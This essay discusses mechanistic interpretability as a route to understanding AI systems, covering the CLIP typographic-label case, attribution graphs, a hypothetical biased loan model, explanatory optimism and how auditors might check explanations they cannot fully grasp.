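Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that research on explainable AI has mostly pursued a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each method answers one kind of question for one kind of user. LIME and counterfactual explanations do this well, but people can't learn from them how the whole system works or how it will behave in new situations. They want researchers to study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by identifying the working parts, locating them in the network and experimenting on them.

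The best example of an explanation taken from a model's internal computation concerns CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label without showing why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases. Anyone could have discovered the weakness by trying a label, but ordinary testing hadn't led anyone to expect it, so looking inside a model can suggest which tests to run.

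This argument is strong for people who need objectual understanding, such as the overseers of high-risk systems whom the European Union's AI Act requires to understand a system's capacities and limitations. It is weaker as a description of what the methods can deliver. Kästner and Crook hope for accounts of a network's entire functional structure, and acknowledge that the work takes much more time and labour. An attribution graph, like a LIME explanation, covers one output. Ameisen and colleagues tried to map the connections that hold across all prompts. They succeeded for small sums, but found the connections mostly hard to understand in other cases.

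### Who does the grasping

A researcher who studies the bracket circuit for a day and then predicts where the model will fail has grasped the explanation in Räz's sense. An applicant who was refused a loan doesn't have time to study a circuit that closely, and would get a summary from someone who had studied it.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an expert finds that the model's internal features for a poor neighbourhood pushed it towards refusing one. When the expert suppresses those features, the model approves the loan. The bank can explain this in one sentence, which the applicant can understand without knowing what a feature is. If the neighbourhood appears only in the postcode, the bank could have learned nearly the same thing by changing the postcode and running the model again. Examining the internal computation is worth the effort when the model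 infers the neighbourhood from several entries at once, because no single change to the form would then reveal its influence.

The applicant still has to trust the expert's label for those features, and even experts who built the method get labels wrong, as they did with arithmetic. Hills's point about passing on understanding also applies. The expert can tell the applicant that the neighbourhood counted against them, but can't pass on the ability to say how the model would treat a different case.

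Reading more graphs would take either more experts or programs that can read them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable. They suggest in passing that it may one day be enough for an AI system to interpret the features. That would help a developer who wants to catch faults automatically. But on Räz's account, if no person can follow the result, nobody has received an explanation, however accurate the program's reading is.

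Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about a more basic limit, that a network might depend on "alien concepts" people could never understand, whatever help they had. They call the opposite view explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both as conjectures and leave the arguments to others. The multiplication network gives optimism some support, because it stopped looking alien once someone chose the right mathematics, but it is tiny and performs an operation people already understood.

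People can check some explanations that they can't fully grasp. Suppose a program analyzes a graph of a model's computation and reports that the model doesn't use an applicant's name. An auditor can have the program predict how suppressing a particular group of features would affect the decision. An engineer can then suppress those features in the original model, and the auditor can compare the result with the prediction.
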